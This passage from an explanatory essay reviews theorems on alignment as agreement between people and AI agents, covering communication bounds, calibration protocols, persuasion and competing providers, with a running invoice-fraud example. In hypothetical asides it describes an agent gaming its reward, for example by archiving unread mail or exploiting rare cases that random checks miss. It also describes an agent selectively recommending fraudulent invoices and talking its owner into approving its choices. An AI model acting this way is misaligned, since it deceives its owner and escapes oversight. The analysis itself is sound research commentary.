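The general bound counts bits from any source. Language models receive a great many bits before anyone rates their answers, because in pretraining they learn to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In an online discussion of the result, a reader suggested to Nayebi that most of alignment might happen during pretraining. Human values might be large, complex and fragile, yet still be almost entirely deducible from the training text. People would then only need to give the model a pointer to the values it had already learned.

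Nayebi replied that this doesn't avoid the lower bound. He described the pointer as a compressed index into a large set of hypotheses. The model can use the pointer only if pretraining has already resolved the same ambiguity among the M objectives, so it still has to get those bits from somewhere. The reader accepted this, but pointed out that 30 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) amount to roughly 10^15 bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are in practice much easier to obtain than others.

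Both are right, because the lower bound limits the number of bits, while the reader's point is about the resources each bit takes. For two agents and ε = 0.01, 10^15 bits of pretraining text would cover about 38 trillion objectives, ignoring constants. If every combination of yes-or-no features had its own objective, that would be enough for at most 45 features. With 60 features, the text would fall short by a factor of about 30,000. Pretraining can therefore make a very long list of objectives practical, but not one that grows exponentially without limit.

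Those figures are generous because they count every bit of the text as informative about values. Much of the text concerns other matters, and documents repeat each other. They also come from many people, whereas the agent works for one owner, so it still needs the pointer to pick that owner out. The pointer could be short. If a model had learned the values of each of the eight billion people alive as separate possibilities, 33 bits would be enough to identify one person. Whether pretraining teaches a model anything so well organised is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

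Nayebi makes a similar argument about brain–computer interfaces, which Elon Musk has proposed as a way to keep people and AI systems aligned. Nayebi argues that if there were too many objectives, even agents with unlimited computing power would need to exchange too many bits. This conclusion also depends on M, the number of objectives. A connection that carried a million bits a second would reduce 900 years of yes-or-no answers to eight hours, but it would still take about a million years if there were one objective for each combination of 60 features.

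### Are "all human values" too many?

Nayebi concludes from the general bound that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable". He proved that the cost grows at least in proportion to M, so his conclusion also depends on the premise that human values amount to an exponentially large number of objectives. He illustrates this with a case in which M is about as large as D, with a separate objective for each state of the world.

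Nayebi expects so many objectives because people may agree about some situations and disagree about others. An owner and her bookkeeper might agree on every invoice except those from relatives, but agree on those too when the sum is small. Each exception splits an objective in two, and enough exceptions would leave a separate objective for every situation. Nayebi thinks this would defeat Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

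But a billion objectives require a lot of communication only if they are unrelated. In the lower bound, every objective has its own states, so learning about one gives an agent no information about the others. If all the objectives concern the same invoice, they share its 30 features. Two agents with a common prior can then exchange their 60 bits and agree at once on every possible function of those features, however many objectives there are. Having one objective for each state of a single world therefore isn't the hard case, at least for agents who share a prior.

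One person also seems unlikely to have a billion unrelated values. She knows roughly what she wants even when she sees a new kind of invoice, so her judgment must come from something much shorter than a list of all possible invoices. Perhaps nobody can write it down, and a learner might need many examples or a lot of computing time to recover it. But the bound for agents with unlimited computing power doesn't measure the number of examples or the computing time.

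"All human values" could also mean the values of all humans, which makes N large as well. The general bound includes a factor of N². For eight billion people, 100 objectives and ε = 0.01, it comes to about 5 trillion bits per person, more than anyone could supply in a lifetime. If each objective were an average of everyone's private ratings, agreement would amount to an opinion poll of everyone alive, and the tree would need about 8,000 bits per person, at most a page of text.

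A poll like this only gets people to agree on what the average opinion is. Someone who thinks the average is wrong would still think so. The framework cannot directly represent this disagreement, because all the agents use the same score function. The closest it comes is to treat the right answer as part of the unknown state and give people different priors about it. They are then like the owner and agent who stayed at 26% and 80%, except that they may have no supplier to call for the answer. If no evidence could settle whether the firm should favour local suppliers over cheap ones, people with different priors on the question will not agree however many bits they exchange. This seems a more serious obstacle to encoding all human values than the length of the list, and it remains even when M is 1.

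Nayebi's practical advice doesn't depend on the strong claim. He recommends that developers choose a small set of objectives for each use of a system, and he is optimistic that many uses need only a few. For a coding agent, he writes, people mainly want complete, documented and working code. Every unrelated objective adds to the cost of agreement, so a shorter list helps even if agreement on the full list would have been feasible. He considers D the more important barrier in practice, but the theorems for unlimited agents support this view only under the restrictions on the agents' messages. The case for it is stronger once agents have to estimate expectations from samples.

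## The cost for agents with limited computing power

The owner and her agent can't average over a billion states before every message, so they estimate their expectations, and their estimates are sometimes wrong. Robin Hanson called such agents "Bayesian wannabes". They understand what an ideal reasoner's expectation is and try to approximate it, but they can't calculate it. According to Aaronson, Hanson showed that, under certain assumptions, two wannabes who openly disagree about an invoice must also disagree about something that doesn't depend on the state of the world, such as the average size of one agent's errors. Different evidence therefore can't fully explain their disagreement.

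Hanson's result doesn't include a procedure by which two wannabes can reach agreement. Aaronson supplied one, but first he had to define success. Agreement alone wasn't enough, because the owner and her agent could agree at once by ignoring their evidence and both saying 1/3, which would be worthless. He therefore required limited agents to imitate ideal ones. They pass if a referee with unlimited computing power, who sees the true state and every message, can do barely better than chance at guessing whether they are ideal reasoners or imitators. To pass, the agents must be able to score any given state and to draw random states from those that either of them would consider possible.

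### Estimating what the other side would say

In the example with four kinds of invoice, an ideal agent states 1/3, hears the owner repeat her 1/2, and infers that the supplier is old. A limited agent has to find this out by sampling.

The agent might start by drawing 100 invoices that fit what it knows, which will be a mixture of kinds 1, 2 and 3. For each of these, it needs to know what the owner would have said, so it draws 100 invoices that she would then have considered possible. Her answer would have depended on how she interpreted the agent's 1/3, so for each of those invoices the agent draws another 100 to estimate what it would have said itself. Its answer would have depended on her opening 1/2, so it needs a fourth round of draws. For invoices of kind 3, the agent calculates that the owner would have said about 0. She said 1/2, so the agent gives those invoices no weight and averages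 over the rest.

The draws form a sampling tree, with one level for each round and the same number of branches, called the branching factor B, at every point. With B = 100 and four levels, the agent makes 100 + 100² + 100³ + 100⁴ draws, or about 101 million, for a problem with four states. Each further message multiplies the work by 100. B can't be much smaller, because if a message has one chance in a thousand, the listener needs about a thousand draws to find a single state that could explain it.

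Sampling alone would not fool the referee if messages depended on sharp thresholds. Suppose the owner should say "high" whenever her expectation is above 0.5, and it is 0.5000001. She would need around 25 trillion draws to make her sampling error as small as the gap between her expectation and 0.5. Aaronson solves this by having everyone, including ideal reasoners, add a little random noise to their numbers, so that two nearly equal expectations produce messages that are hard to tell apart. He used triangular noise, in which small shifts are more likely than large ones. He could not see how to make uniform noise work, because its probability drops abruptly at the edges. Adding the noise only doubles the bound on the number of messages, from 1/(δε²) to 2/(δε²).

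### Why the running time is exponential in D

Nayebi extended this method to many agents, several objectives and different priors. Each agent must be able to score any state and to draw states from every other agent's prior, an ability he compares to a bounded theory of mind, or a limited capacity to model what others believe. The agents also need enough memory for their sampling trees and current estimates, and their messages must include noise without abrupt edges. He uses the noise as a simple model of an agent that obscures its intentions, and lists it among the factors that can make agreement exponentially harder. In Aaronson's procedure, however, the noise makes imitation possible, and imitation requires so much computation because of the sampling tree.

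Theory of mind may be the hardest of these abilities to supply. The owner would have to sample invoices from her agent's prior, which she can't read. She would then have to imagine the agent imagining her, going one level deeper with each message. In the earlier version of the paper, Nayebi cites some studies that found people have a limit of about four levels, and others in which people managed at least seven.

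The tree has to be as deep as the conversation is long. In Nayebi's analysis, even unlimited agents may need on the order of N²D messages to find a common prior, so for limited agents this part takes roughly B to the power N²D steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. His theorem requires B to be at least 40/ε, which is 400 for ε = 0.1. With two agents and the four kinds of invoice, that gives roughly 400^16 steps, a number with 42 digits. For an invoice with 30 features, the number of steps has about 11 billion digits. D grows exponentially with the number of features, so the running time grows doubly exponentially. The formula also includes the owner's time at each step, because she has to draw and score states too.

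More sampling would not help the owner and agent who are stuck at 26% and 80%, because their exchange turns up no new facts.

### A number with 19 trillion digits

A common prior removes the term that contains D, but the bound is still enormous. Nayebi works out an example with two agents, one objective and ε = δ = ρ = 1/2, where ρ is the advantage that the agents may leave the referee. The agents only need to come within 0.5 of each other half the time, yet the bound is about 10^(10^13.28) calls to the scoring and sampling routines. That number has about 19 trillion digits, while the estimated number of atoms in the universe has about 80.

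This is an upper bound on the work in one demanding procedure, so that procedure may need fewer calls, and so may other methods. The bound is large mostly because of the number of messages it allows for. Errors build up from level to level, so the branching factor has to grow with the number of messages, R, and the total is roughly 1,100 to the power R³. Nayebi's formula allows for 18,432 messages, while Aaronson's theorem for two agents with a common prior needs at most 16. With 16 messages, the same formula gives a number with about 12,500 digits.

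That is still hopeless. Aaronson's own figure for the two-agent case is more than 2^36,864 calls, but he thought numbers this large were due more to his method than to agreement itself. His agents can't directly sample states that fit the messages they have heard, so they have to draw a huge number of states in advance and keep the few that turn out to fit. He expected real agents to have at least some ability to sample based on what they hear, and he conjectured that a better analysis would make the exponent much smaller.

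The bound can be huge even when the task is easy. In an earlier version of his paper, Nayebi worked out the same example for a task with only one possible state. An agent could find the answer by scoring that state once, and two agents who did so would agree exactly. Even with that version's smaller constants, the bound is a number with 26 billion digits.

Methods that need less computation also exist for larger tasks. Two agents with a common prior can each draw states from it and count how often each state comes up. Each then tells the other which group of states it knows it is in, as in the 60-bit exchange. By a standard estimate of sampling error, 4D/(δε)² draws each are enough for their expectations to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. For the four kinds of invoice (D = 4) and ε = δ = 1/2, this is 256 draws each. The referee would have nothing to detect, because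 the messages only report what the agents know, which a limited agent can do as well as an ideal one.

Aaronson was aware of this kind of shortcut and assumed that the agents know too much to tell each other everything, since otherwise they would do so. That assumption is reasonable for two people with a lifetime of memories, but less so for 30 features of an invoice. With 30 features and ε = δ = 0.1, the tally takes about 43 trillion draws, or 12 hours at a billion draws a second. With 60 features it would take about 1.5 million years. A large D is therefore an obstacle for agents that can't exploit any pattern in the task, but the tally's work grows in proportion to D, not exponentially.

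### States that random draws miss

Nayebi also has a lower bound for limited agents, which he describes in his June 2026 talk as a result about sampling-tree protocols. For any such protocol, there is a task and a pair of agents, with priors at least ν apart, for which the protocol must draw on the order of 1/ν samples before either agent sends a message. The hard case involves a state so rare that random draws almost never hit it. If ν is about e^(−D), the protocol needs about e^D samples.

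With 30 features, e^(−D) is a probability of one in a number with 466 million digits. If all the states were equally likely, each would have a probability of about one in a billion, and finding a particular one would take about a billion draws, which is a lot for a person but not for a computer.

Two agents whose priors are only e^(−D) apart also expect almost the same score before they take account of what they know. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a distance of ν between the priors can change the expected score by at most ν/2. Nayebi's definition of agreement compares expectations after the agents have taken account of what they know, which can magnify a small difference. If both agents knew that they were in the rare state or one much like it, one might expect a score of 1 and the other a score of 0. But the definition allows them to disagree with probability up to δ, and this situation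 would be far less likely than that.

Nayebi's definition of agreement allows large differences in rare cases, as the owner and her agent show. They are 54 points apart only when a new supplier's bank details have changed. The owner estimates that this happens with about 7% of new suppliers' invoices, and the agent estimates 2.5%. For all other invoices, the gap is under 5 points. With ε = δ = 0.1, they therefore already agree by this definition before they exchange any messages.

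The same is true of any two agents who have the same information and whose priors differ by ν < εδ. The gap between their expectations, averaged over everything they might know, is at most ν, so the probability that it exceeds ε is at most ν/ε, which is less than δ. For ε = δ = 0.1, this covers every ν below 0.01, and at ν = 0.01 the lower bound is only about 100 samples. When 1/ν is astronomically large, the difference in priors can't be what keeps the agents from agreeing. The bound seems to measure how many random samples it takes to draw a rare state, which agreement in this sense doesn't require.

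An owner may still care a great deal about rare states, and Nayebi notes that his framework can model them. One way would be to make invoices with changed bank details a separate objective whose states include no other invoices, so that the 54-point gap counts in full. How much sampling this takes depends on where the invoices come from. If the owner and agent wait for them to arrive in the ordinary mail, they will see between 15 and 40 invoices from new suppliers for each one with changed details. They can avoid this wait if the owner can write test invoices herself.

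### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Reward hacking means that a system earns a high measured reward in a way its designers did not want. For example, an office agent rewarded for an empty inbox might archive unread messages. Nayebi concludes from the bound on rare states that "reward hacking is globally inevitable", and he adds in his talk that every reward function can be hacked somewhere.

This goes well beyond what Nayebi proves. Reward hacking requires a gap between the reward and the real goal, and a system that finds and exploits it. Nayebi's agents all share one score function and are trying to agree, and their actions don't change how often each state occurs. An agent that archives unread letters makes the states that earn it a reward more frequent.

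Nayebi also bases the claim on his bound for unlimited agents who change their minds gradually. That bound contains the product Dν, which is practically zero when ν = e^(−D). It therefore adds nothing to the sampling bound in the case where the sampling bound becomes exponential.

A weaker claim does hold. For any fixed number of random checks, there are tasks where an agent could learn to exploit a problem that the checks are likely to miss. For example, if the owner checks 1,000 randomly chosen pieces of the agent's work, she has a 99% chance of missing a problem that affects one in 100,000. An agent whose training rewards results might stumble on such a case and learn to bring about more of them, as a fraudster would. The problem would then no longer be rare, so random checks might find it if the owner recognised it, but the contract could be gone by then. Whether this will happen in a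 particular system depends on how its reward goes wrong and what its training leads it to try, which the theorem doesn't describe.

The weaker claim is enough to support Nayebi's practical advice. He recommends that developers concentrate on "safety-critical slices", the parts of a task where mistakes matter most, instead of checking everything equally. He also recommends that they search those parts as an adversary would and set a separate ε and δ for each. For example, the owner could check every payment to a changed bank account and only a few of the travel bookings.

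### A machine that can tell more situations apart

Nayebi's computationally limited agents may struggle to average over the states, but they all work with the same list of states. A machine with more memory than its user might also draw distinctions that the user can't follow. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) studies how much the machine must then communicate.

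In this model, an environment produces a sequence of observations, and each agent tracks them with a fixed number of memory nodes. Two histories of observations belong to the same class for an agent if any controller of its size would receive the same later observations, with the same probabilities, after either history. In a small test environment with five possible observations, Nixon found 781 classes for an agent with 16 nodes and 289 for an agent with one. There are 781 sequences of up to four observations, including the empty one, so the larger agent seems to have distinguished every history.

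Suppose the office agent can distinguish five kinds of changed bank details that all look the same to the owner. If it may send her only two bits per invoice, it has four possible messages, so at least two kinds must share a message, and she can't always tell which one the agent means. Nixon proves more generally that with R bits per step, some misunderstanding is unavoidable if one of the receiver's classes contains more than 2^R of the sender's and comes up with positive probability. If all classes come up equally often, the threshold is the base-2 logarithm of the number of sender classes divided by the number of receiver classes. For 781 and 289 classes it is about 1.4 bits per step, and in simulations misunderstanding fell sharply near that rate.

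The size of the unavoidable misunderstanding is less clear. Nixon sets its minimum average over all histories at the smallest difference in intent between two classes that the receiver might confuse. But the counting argument shows only that the receiver will sometimes confuse them. If the two kinds of bank details that share a message appear in one in a million invoices, the average harm should be about a million times smaller than the harm in one such case. The rate an agent needs also falls when some classes are much more common than others. In one of Nixon's benchmarks, it was up to 19 times lower than the ratio of classes suggests.

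Nixon separates the theorems from weaker claims. The proof that a high enough rate is also sufficient covers only one-way communication in which the classes at each step are independent of earlier ones. For environments where the past matters, Nixon gives an argument but not yet a full proof. Nixon calls the implications for RLHF, debate and oversight qualitative. The paper predicts that the number of bits grows in proportion to the gap in capacity, measured as that logarithm, but gives no figure for a real model and a real person, because nobody knows how to count the classes of either.

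Another problem with applying the theorem to RLHF is the direction of the messages. The theorem concerns messages from the agent with more classes to the agent with fewer, but in RLHF the feedback goes from the person to the machine. Nixon treats the threshold as a minimum for this feedback, where a choice between two answers carries at most one bit. The theorem is a better fit for an agent that explains its plans to its owner.

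Even there, the standard is high, because the owner has to recover the agent's beliefs about the state, the value it expects and the action it means to take, all of which this model counts as "intent". If she only has to decide whether to stop a payment, one bit from the agent is enough, as long as she can trust it to send the right one.

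## Replacing shared priors with calibration and simple communication

The owner and her agent were stuck at 26% and 80% because nothing either of them said could show which of them was wrong. They can check their percentages against actual outcomes if the firm keeps meeting new suppliers with changed bank details and learns each time whether the invoice was genuine. If half of these invoices turn out to be genuine, both have to move to 50%, whatever priors they started from.

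*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) builds an agreement theorem on this idea. It replaces the common prior and the assumption of perfect reasoning with a requirement that the parties be calibrated, which means that when a party says 60%, the event happens in 60% of those cases. Calibration requires much less than perfect reasoning. For example, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated.

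A conversation needs a somewhat stronger condition, called conversation calibration. In any given round, a party's number must be right on average across all the cases in which it gave that number in reply to a particular number from the other party.

### A doctor and a model

Collina and colleagues use the example of a doctor who works with a predictive model. The model was trained on data from far more patients than the doctor will ever see, but the doctor notices things that are hard to encode, such as how a patient reacts to touch.

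Suppose a model and a doctor are predicting appendicitis, and the model first predicts 60% for each of 100 patients. The doctor examines them, finds 80 tender, and predicts 65% for those 80 and 40% for the other 20. She is conversation calibrated if 52 of the 80 and 8 of the 20 turn out to have appendicitis. In that case the model's first prediction was calibrated too, since 60 of the 100 have it.

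With ε = 0.1, the first 80 conversations end there, because 60% and 65% differ by less than 0.1. For the other 20 patients, the model answers again. It might interpret the blood tests in light of the doctor's doubts. If it has nothing to add, it can repeat her 40%, which is calibrated because hers was. Later a scan or an operation shows them both who had appendicitis, and they go on to the next patients.

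An ideal reasoner with a correct prior would be right on average given everything said so far, so such reasoners always meet the condition. A much simpler party can meet it too, because it only has to track its own current prediction and the other party's last one. If both sort their predictions into ten ranges, there are a hundred possible pairs to track per round. Collina and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that makes any existing model conversation calibrated, whoever it talks to. The algorithm can't calibrate the doctor, so the theorem has to assume that she is calibrated too.

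The conversation is short because every substantial change makes the predictions more accurate. For the 20 patients without tenderness, the model's 60% has an average squared error of 0.28, and the doctor's 40% has 0.24. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the gap between 60% and 40%. Whenever a calibrated party moves away from the last prediction, the average squared error falls by the square of the gap in this way. So as long as the two parties' predictions differ by more than ε in more than a share δ of all cases, each round lowers the average squared error by more than ε²δ. As in Aaronson's proof, this can happen at most 1/(ε²δ) times.

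The bound is again 1,000 rounds for ε = δ = 0.1, but it no longer depends on Aaronson's assumptions about priors and reasoning. The formal version allows for imperfect calibration and gives a bound of 2,000 rounds.

The doctor has to decide whether to operate, and she may not need a percentage to do that. In a second version of the protocol, the parties exchange only the actions they recommend. They stop when each party's own predictions put the other's recommendation within ε of the best action. This takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 in the example. Progress is measured by the doctor's average benefit, which rises by about ε in each disputed case, whereas the squared error in the first version fell by only ε². The bound also doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes. If the parties had to agree on the probabilities of 50 different diagnoses, the bound would be 50,000 rounds for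 exchanging numbers but still 100 for exchanging actions.

### A billion cases

These bounds apply only after the parties have been through enough cases, on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) for the algorithm that Collina and colleagues use. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is a billion cases, ignoring constants, and a firm with a thousand invoices a day would need about 2,700 years to collect them. If both are 0.2, it is about two million cases, which would take the firm a little over five years. A developer serving thousands of firms could collect enough cases much sooner, but only by treating all the firms' owners as a single party.

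The figure is an upper bound for one algorithm, and it doesn't depend on D. The theorem also makes no assumption about where the cases come from. Its δ is a share of the cases that arrive, even if an adversary chooses them, rather than a probability under a shared prior. The owner can still be defrauded, because calibration only concerns averages. If she and the agent agree that a certain kind of invoice has a 95% chance of being genuine, and 95% of those invoices are, both are calibrated, but the fraudster still collects on the other 5%.

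### What takes the place of the scan?

A scan shows whether a patient had appendicitis, and a supplier can eventually confirm whether an invoice was genuine. It is less clear how to determine whether the agent did what the owner wanted.

One option is for the agent to learn to predict the owner's later verdict. After it has tidied a folder, for example, she could score the result 1 or 0. But her verdict might depend on what the agent said to her, whereas the result of a scan doesn't depend on what the doctor and the model said to each other. An agent that talked her into liking its choices could be perfectly calibrated. She would also have to judge every case, including the ones she uses the agent to avoid looking at. If the agent deleted the only copy of a contract, she might not know how to score that until she needed the contract years later.

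The version with recommended actions doesn't have to learn values, because it assumes both parties already know a utility function that gives the value of each action for each outcome. Only the outcome is uncertain. The doctor's view of how bad an unnecessary operation is, compared with a burst appendix, is therefore an input to the protocol, and somebody has to find it out in another way.

Observed outcomes can replace a common prior on questions of fact, but no amount of invoice data can settle a question of value, such as whether the firm should favour local suppliers over cheap ones.

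### Agreement on a useless answer

If the doctor and the model both assign every patient a 60% chance of appendicitis, and 60% of patients have it, they are calibrated and agree immediately, but their estimates don't distinguish the patients who have appendicitis from those who don't. The same can happen with ideal reasoners, as in the example of the invoice that is genuine exactly when two privately known facts match.

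This cannot happen if the parties' information consists of substitutes, meaning that one party's evidence is worth less to someone who already has the other's. Two tests for the same infection are usually substitutes, while two halves of a password are the opposite, because each is worthless alone. Frongillo and colleagues proved that when evidence consists of substitutes, people who agree closely are also close to the answer they would reach by pooling everything they know.

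But the parties have to agree very closely. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of this result in which agreement within ε leaves an error of at most 10 times the cube root of ε. For ε = 0.1 that bound is 4.6, which is no restriction on numbers between 0 and 1. To lower the bound to 0.1, the parties would have to agree to within one millionth, and with δ = 0.1 the bound on the conversation's length would rise from 1,000 rounds to ten trillion. Real conversations may do far better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

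*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a weaker condition, called weak learnability. It requires that whenever some rule using all the evidence predicts better than a constant guess, at least one party has a rule using only its own evidence that also beats the constant guess, if only slightly. This must hold for every distribution of cases, so it also holds for the cases still in dispute after a few rounds. The small advantages add up over the conversation, much as the technique called boosting combines many weak predictors into a strong one.

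The parties have to do a little more than stay calibrated. Across all the cases where a party receives one particular number and gives one particular reply, that reply must predict at least as well as any rule in the party's repertoire.

Linear rules meet the condition. In a point score, for example, the doctor gives points for tenderness, the model gives points for blood values, and the total determines the risk. Over many cases, two parties who use such scores end up about as accurate as the best point score based on all the evidence, without having to show each other that evidence. This holds for any sequence of cases. Collina and colleagues also prove that the parties have to talk, because sometimes no way of combining their two opening predictions does as well. Their approach also requires weak learnability, because wherever it fails, there are predictions that neither party could improve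 with its own rules but that a joint rule would beat.

This guarantee holds for the invoice with the two matching facts, but it is useless there. Neither fact alone makes the invoice more likely to be genuine, so the best point score is always 50%, and two parties who agree on 50% have matched it. A point score would miss a fraud that shows only when two harmless-looking facts fail to match, so an owner would want to know how good the best point score is on her firm's mail before relying on the theorem.

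### Short conversations that a computer can find

People making a decision together can ask each other questions instead of trading predictions. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) covers every possible protocol. In its model, two parties each make a private observation, a third party acts on what they tell it, and all three receive the same reward. The task's communication complexity, CC, is the fewest bits with which any protocol could reach a given average reward, however hard that protocol is to find.

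Finding a useful protocol can be very hard even if CC is 1. To send a useful bit, a party has to divide its possible observations into two groups, and a thousand observations can form two groups in about 2^1000 ways.

Bedaywi and colleagues avoid this search by simplifying the task first. Their algorithm gives each party a list of yes-or-no questions about that party's observation, and treats observations with the same answers as identical. It chooses the questions so that, for any action, this grouping barely changes the reward over any block of cases that combines a set of one party's observations with a set of the other's. The parties then can't tell the simplified task from the original through a short conversation, so the best short protocol for one does nearly as well on the other. The two parties answer all their questions, and the third takes the action that is best on average given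 the answers. The method is called regularity-based coarsening because it strengthens a regularity lemma from graph theory, which approximates a large table by a small number of blocks.

The number of bits doesn't depend on how many observations are possible, but it grows exponentially with CC. With two possible actions and a loss of at most 0.1 in average reward, it is on the order of 200 × 2^CC, or 1,600 bits for CC = 3 and about 210 million for CC = 20.

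The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of a table that lists every possible observation. For an invoice with 30 features, each party could have up to 2^30 possible observations, so the table could have 2^60 entries. The two parties could tell each other everything in 60 bits, while the formula gives 400 bits even for CC = 1. Unless the constant it leaves out is small, the bound at this accuracy is lower than the number of bits needed for full disclosure only when there are far more possible observations than any computer could list. The algorithm tries coarse groupings first, so on a particular task it may need far fewer bits than the bound.

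Some exponential growth seems unavoidable, at least for perfect decisions. Unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently (P = NP), no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a perfect protocol with fewer than about 2^(CC−2) bits. The proof uses a network whose points must be coloured so that linked points have different colours. Each party receives a point, and they must decide whether their points are the same or linked. If they have a colouring, one party names its point's colour and the other says whether its own matches. Conversely, any short perfect protocol yields a colouring with few colours, which is NP-hard to find. The coarsening algorithm, however, accepts a small loss of reward, and the hardness result doesn't exclude a much shorter protocol for nearly perfect decisions.

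### Agreeing at once and being wrong

Bedaywi and colleagues also measured how badly agreement can fail. Suppose the owner and the agent each hold a number from 0 to 1,023, and a payment code is the remainder when the sum of their numbers is divided by 1,024. They earn a reward only if they name the right code, and the reward is very slightly larger if that code is 0. They could get it right every time by telling each other their numbers, which takes 20 bits.

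If they only tell each other which code they would choose, both say 0, because each considers all 1,024 codes equally likely and 0 carries a slightly higher reward. They agree at once, learn nothing from each other, and are right about 0.1% of the time. Bedaywi and colleagues construct such tasks at every level of complexity. The agents agree immediately but obtain a reward of only about 2^(−CC/2), when nearly 1 was possible.

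In other tasks the first agreement doesn't last. Suppose two parties receive numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are either equal or one apart, and have to say which. They can settle this with two bits, by each saying whether its number is odd or even. But suppose they only exchange their best guesses, and each possible equal pair is one and a half times as likely as each possible unequal pair. A party that holds 500 puts the chance that the numbers are equal at 43%, because the other number could also be 499 or 501. A party that holds 1 puts the chance at 60%, because the only other possibility is 2.

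Two parties with numbers near 500 therefore both say "different" in the first round and learn only that neither has 1 or 1,000. In the second round they rule out 2 and 999, and so on, for about 250 rounds on average before somebody's guess changes. Bedaywi and colleagues call agreement lasting when no further exchange could change anyone's recommendation. Lasting agreement between two parties secures at least about 2^(−CC/2) of the achievable reward, but reaching it can take longer than reading out the numbers in full, as it does here.

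They prove that weakly learnable tasks always have low communication complexity, so low complexity is the less restrictive condition. But unlike the method of Collina and colleagues, theirs requires the protocol's designer to know the joint distribution of the parties' observations in advance. The parties must also reason from that distribution, which amounts to a common prior that is also correct. An owner with years of recorded outcomes could use the protocols based on calibration. If she had a reliable model of her mail but few outcomes, coarsening would suit her better, as long as the table was small enough.

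### An adviser with its own goals

If the agent is rewarded for emptying the inbox and the owner wants to avoid fraud, they no longer share a reward, and the agent may choose what to tell her based on its own goal. Economists study this as Bayesian persuasion, in which an informed sender commits to a rule for what it will reveal, and a receiver who knows the rule then acts in her own interest.

Suppose that of 100 invoices with changed bank details, 26 are genuine. The agent can tell which, and wants the owner to pay as many as possible. If it told her the truth, she would pay 26. Instead it recommends all 26 genuine invoices and 26 of the 74 fraudulent ones. Each recommended invoice is then equally likely to be genuine or fraudulent, so if paying a fraudulent invoice is as bad as refusing a genuine one, she has no reason to refuse. She pays 52 invoices and makes the right decision on 74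 of the 100, the same number as if she had refused them all.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how much a receiver can gain from such a sender when she must guess several yes-or-no facts. She scores a point for each correct guess, and the sender scores a point whenever she guesses yes. If the facts are independent, she gains nothing, as with the single invoice. If they are related, the sender may be unable to mislead her about one fact without revealing something about another. In an example with six facts, her expected score rises 26%, from 3.1 to 3.9.

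The receiver's score can never rise by more than half. For each fact, the two scores add up to at most one point if the true answer is no and two points if it is yes, so the sender's gain limits the receiver's. The sender can always gain a good deal by naming the true combination of facts together with a second one drawn at random from the prior, without saying which is which. The receiver then loses nothing by guessing yes wherever either combination has a yes. From this, Yachbes and Tardos calculate that when the sender does as well as possible, the receiver gains at most half of the points she would have missed using the prior alone. Since she gets at least half of the facts right from the prior, this gain is at most half of her original score.

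The 3/2 is an upper limit on how much this sender's advice can help, and the advice may not help at all. The receiver is guaranteed only to do no worse than if she ignored the sender, and only if she shares its prior and knows its rule. An owner who doesn't know her agent's rule has no such protection. If she trusted the agent and it recommended paying every invoice, she would pay all 74 fraudulent ones.

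### Competing providers

The receiver may be able to do much better with several advisers who want different things. In their work on competition, Collina and colleagues imagine drug companies that each offer doctors a model that favours good treatment but also the company's own drug. Suppose there are three companies, and each earns the same bonus when the doctor prescribes its drug. The bonuses add up to the same total whichever of the three drugs she chooses, so the average of the companies' goals is the doctor's goal plus a constant.

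The theorem generalises this. It requires that some weighted average of the providers' utilities, plus a constant, is within ε of the user's utility for every action and outcome, and that a perfectly aligned model could lead the user to her best action. Then in every Nash equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing only its own model, the user's utility is within 2ε of what she would get from a perfectly aligned model.

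To see why, suppose the three companies have settled on models that leave the doctor noticeably worse off than that. If any one of them switched to an honest model, she would prescribe the best drug. The average of the three companies' gains from this change equals the doctor's gain, which is positive, so at least one company would profit from switching. The companies were therefore not in equilibrium.

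The argument covers only one company changing its behavior at a time, so it offers no protection if the companies collude. It also assumes, once again, a commonly known prior, as well as that all the models have the same information and that the user sees how each model behaves before she decides how to use it. In another version, she tests all the models and then uses only the one that serves her best. The 2ε bound then holds even if an aligned model couldn't lead her all the way to the best action.

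Collina and colleagues tested whether such weighted averages exist. In one experiment, a language model with one prompt stood in for the user and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios, and 100 reworded prompts produced the imperfect copies. The best weighted average of the copies had about 52% less squared error than the best single copy. With film ratings, where the target was the average of real people's ratings, the reduction was 71%. Equal weights did worse than the best single model for the film ratings, so the weights matter, but the theorem doesn't require anyone to know them.

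These results make the condition more plausible, but they report the average error, while the theorem's ε is the largest error over all actions and outcomes. A weighted average could be close to the owner's wishes on nearly all her mail and far from them on the contract folder. For the version in which she picks one model, the proof only needs the weighted average to be close in expectation over the outcomes that arise in equilibrium or with an honest model.

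*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the result to many users with different goals. The guarantee needs a stronger condition if a provider has to give every user the same model instead of a different one for each user, as chatbots that remember past conversations are beginning to do.

Competition helps in these theorems because the providers' biases cancel out, but a bias they all share does not. If every office agent has learned to clear inboxes quickly, every weighted average of their goals favours clearing inboxes quickly too, and adding another provider of the same kind doesn't help. Someone would have to compare the agents' goals with the owner's to find out whether they differ in the right ways. The researchers could do this in their experiments because they already had the user's ratings.

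## Learning goals from people who choose imperfectly

Most of the theorems so far take the score function as given, but the owner can't write hers down. The agent has to infer it from her choices, such as which supplier she picks or which of two answers she rates higher. Those choices depend on haste, habit and mistakes as well as on what she wants, and the agent sees only the choices.

### One record of orders, two opposite goals

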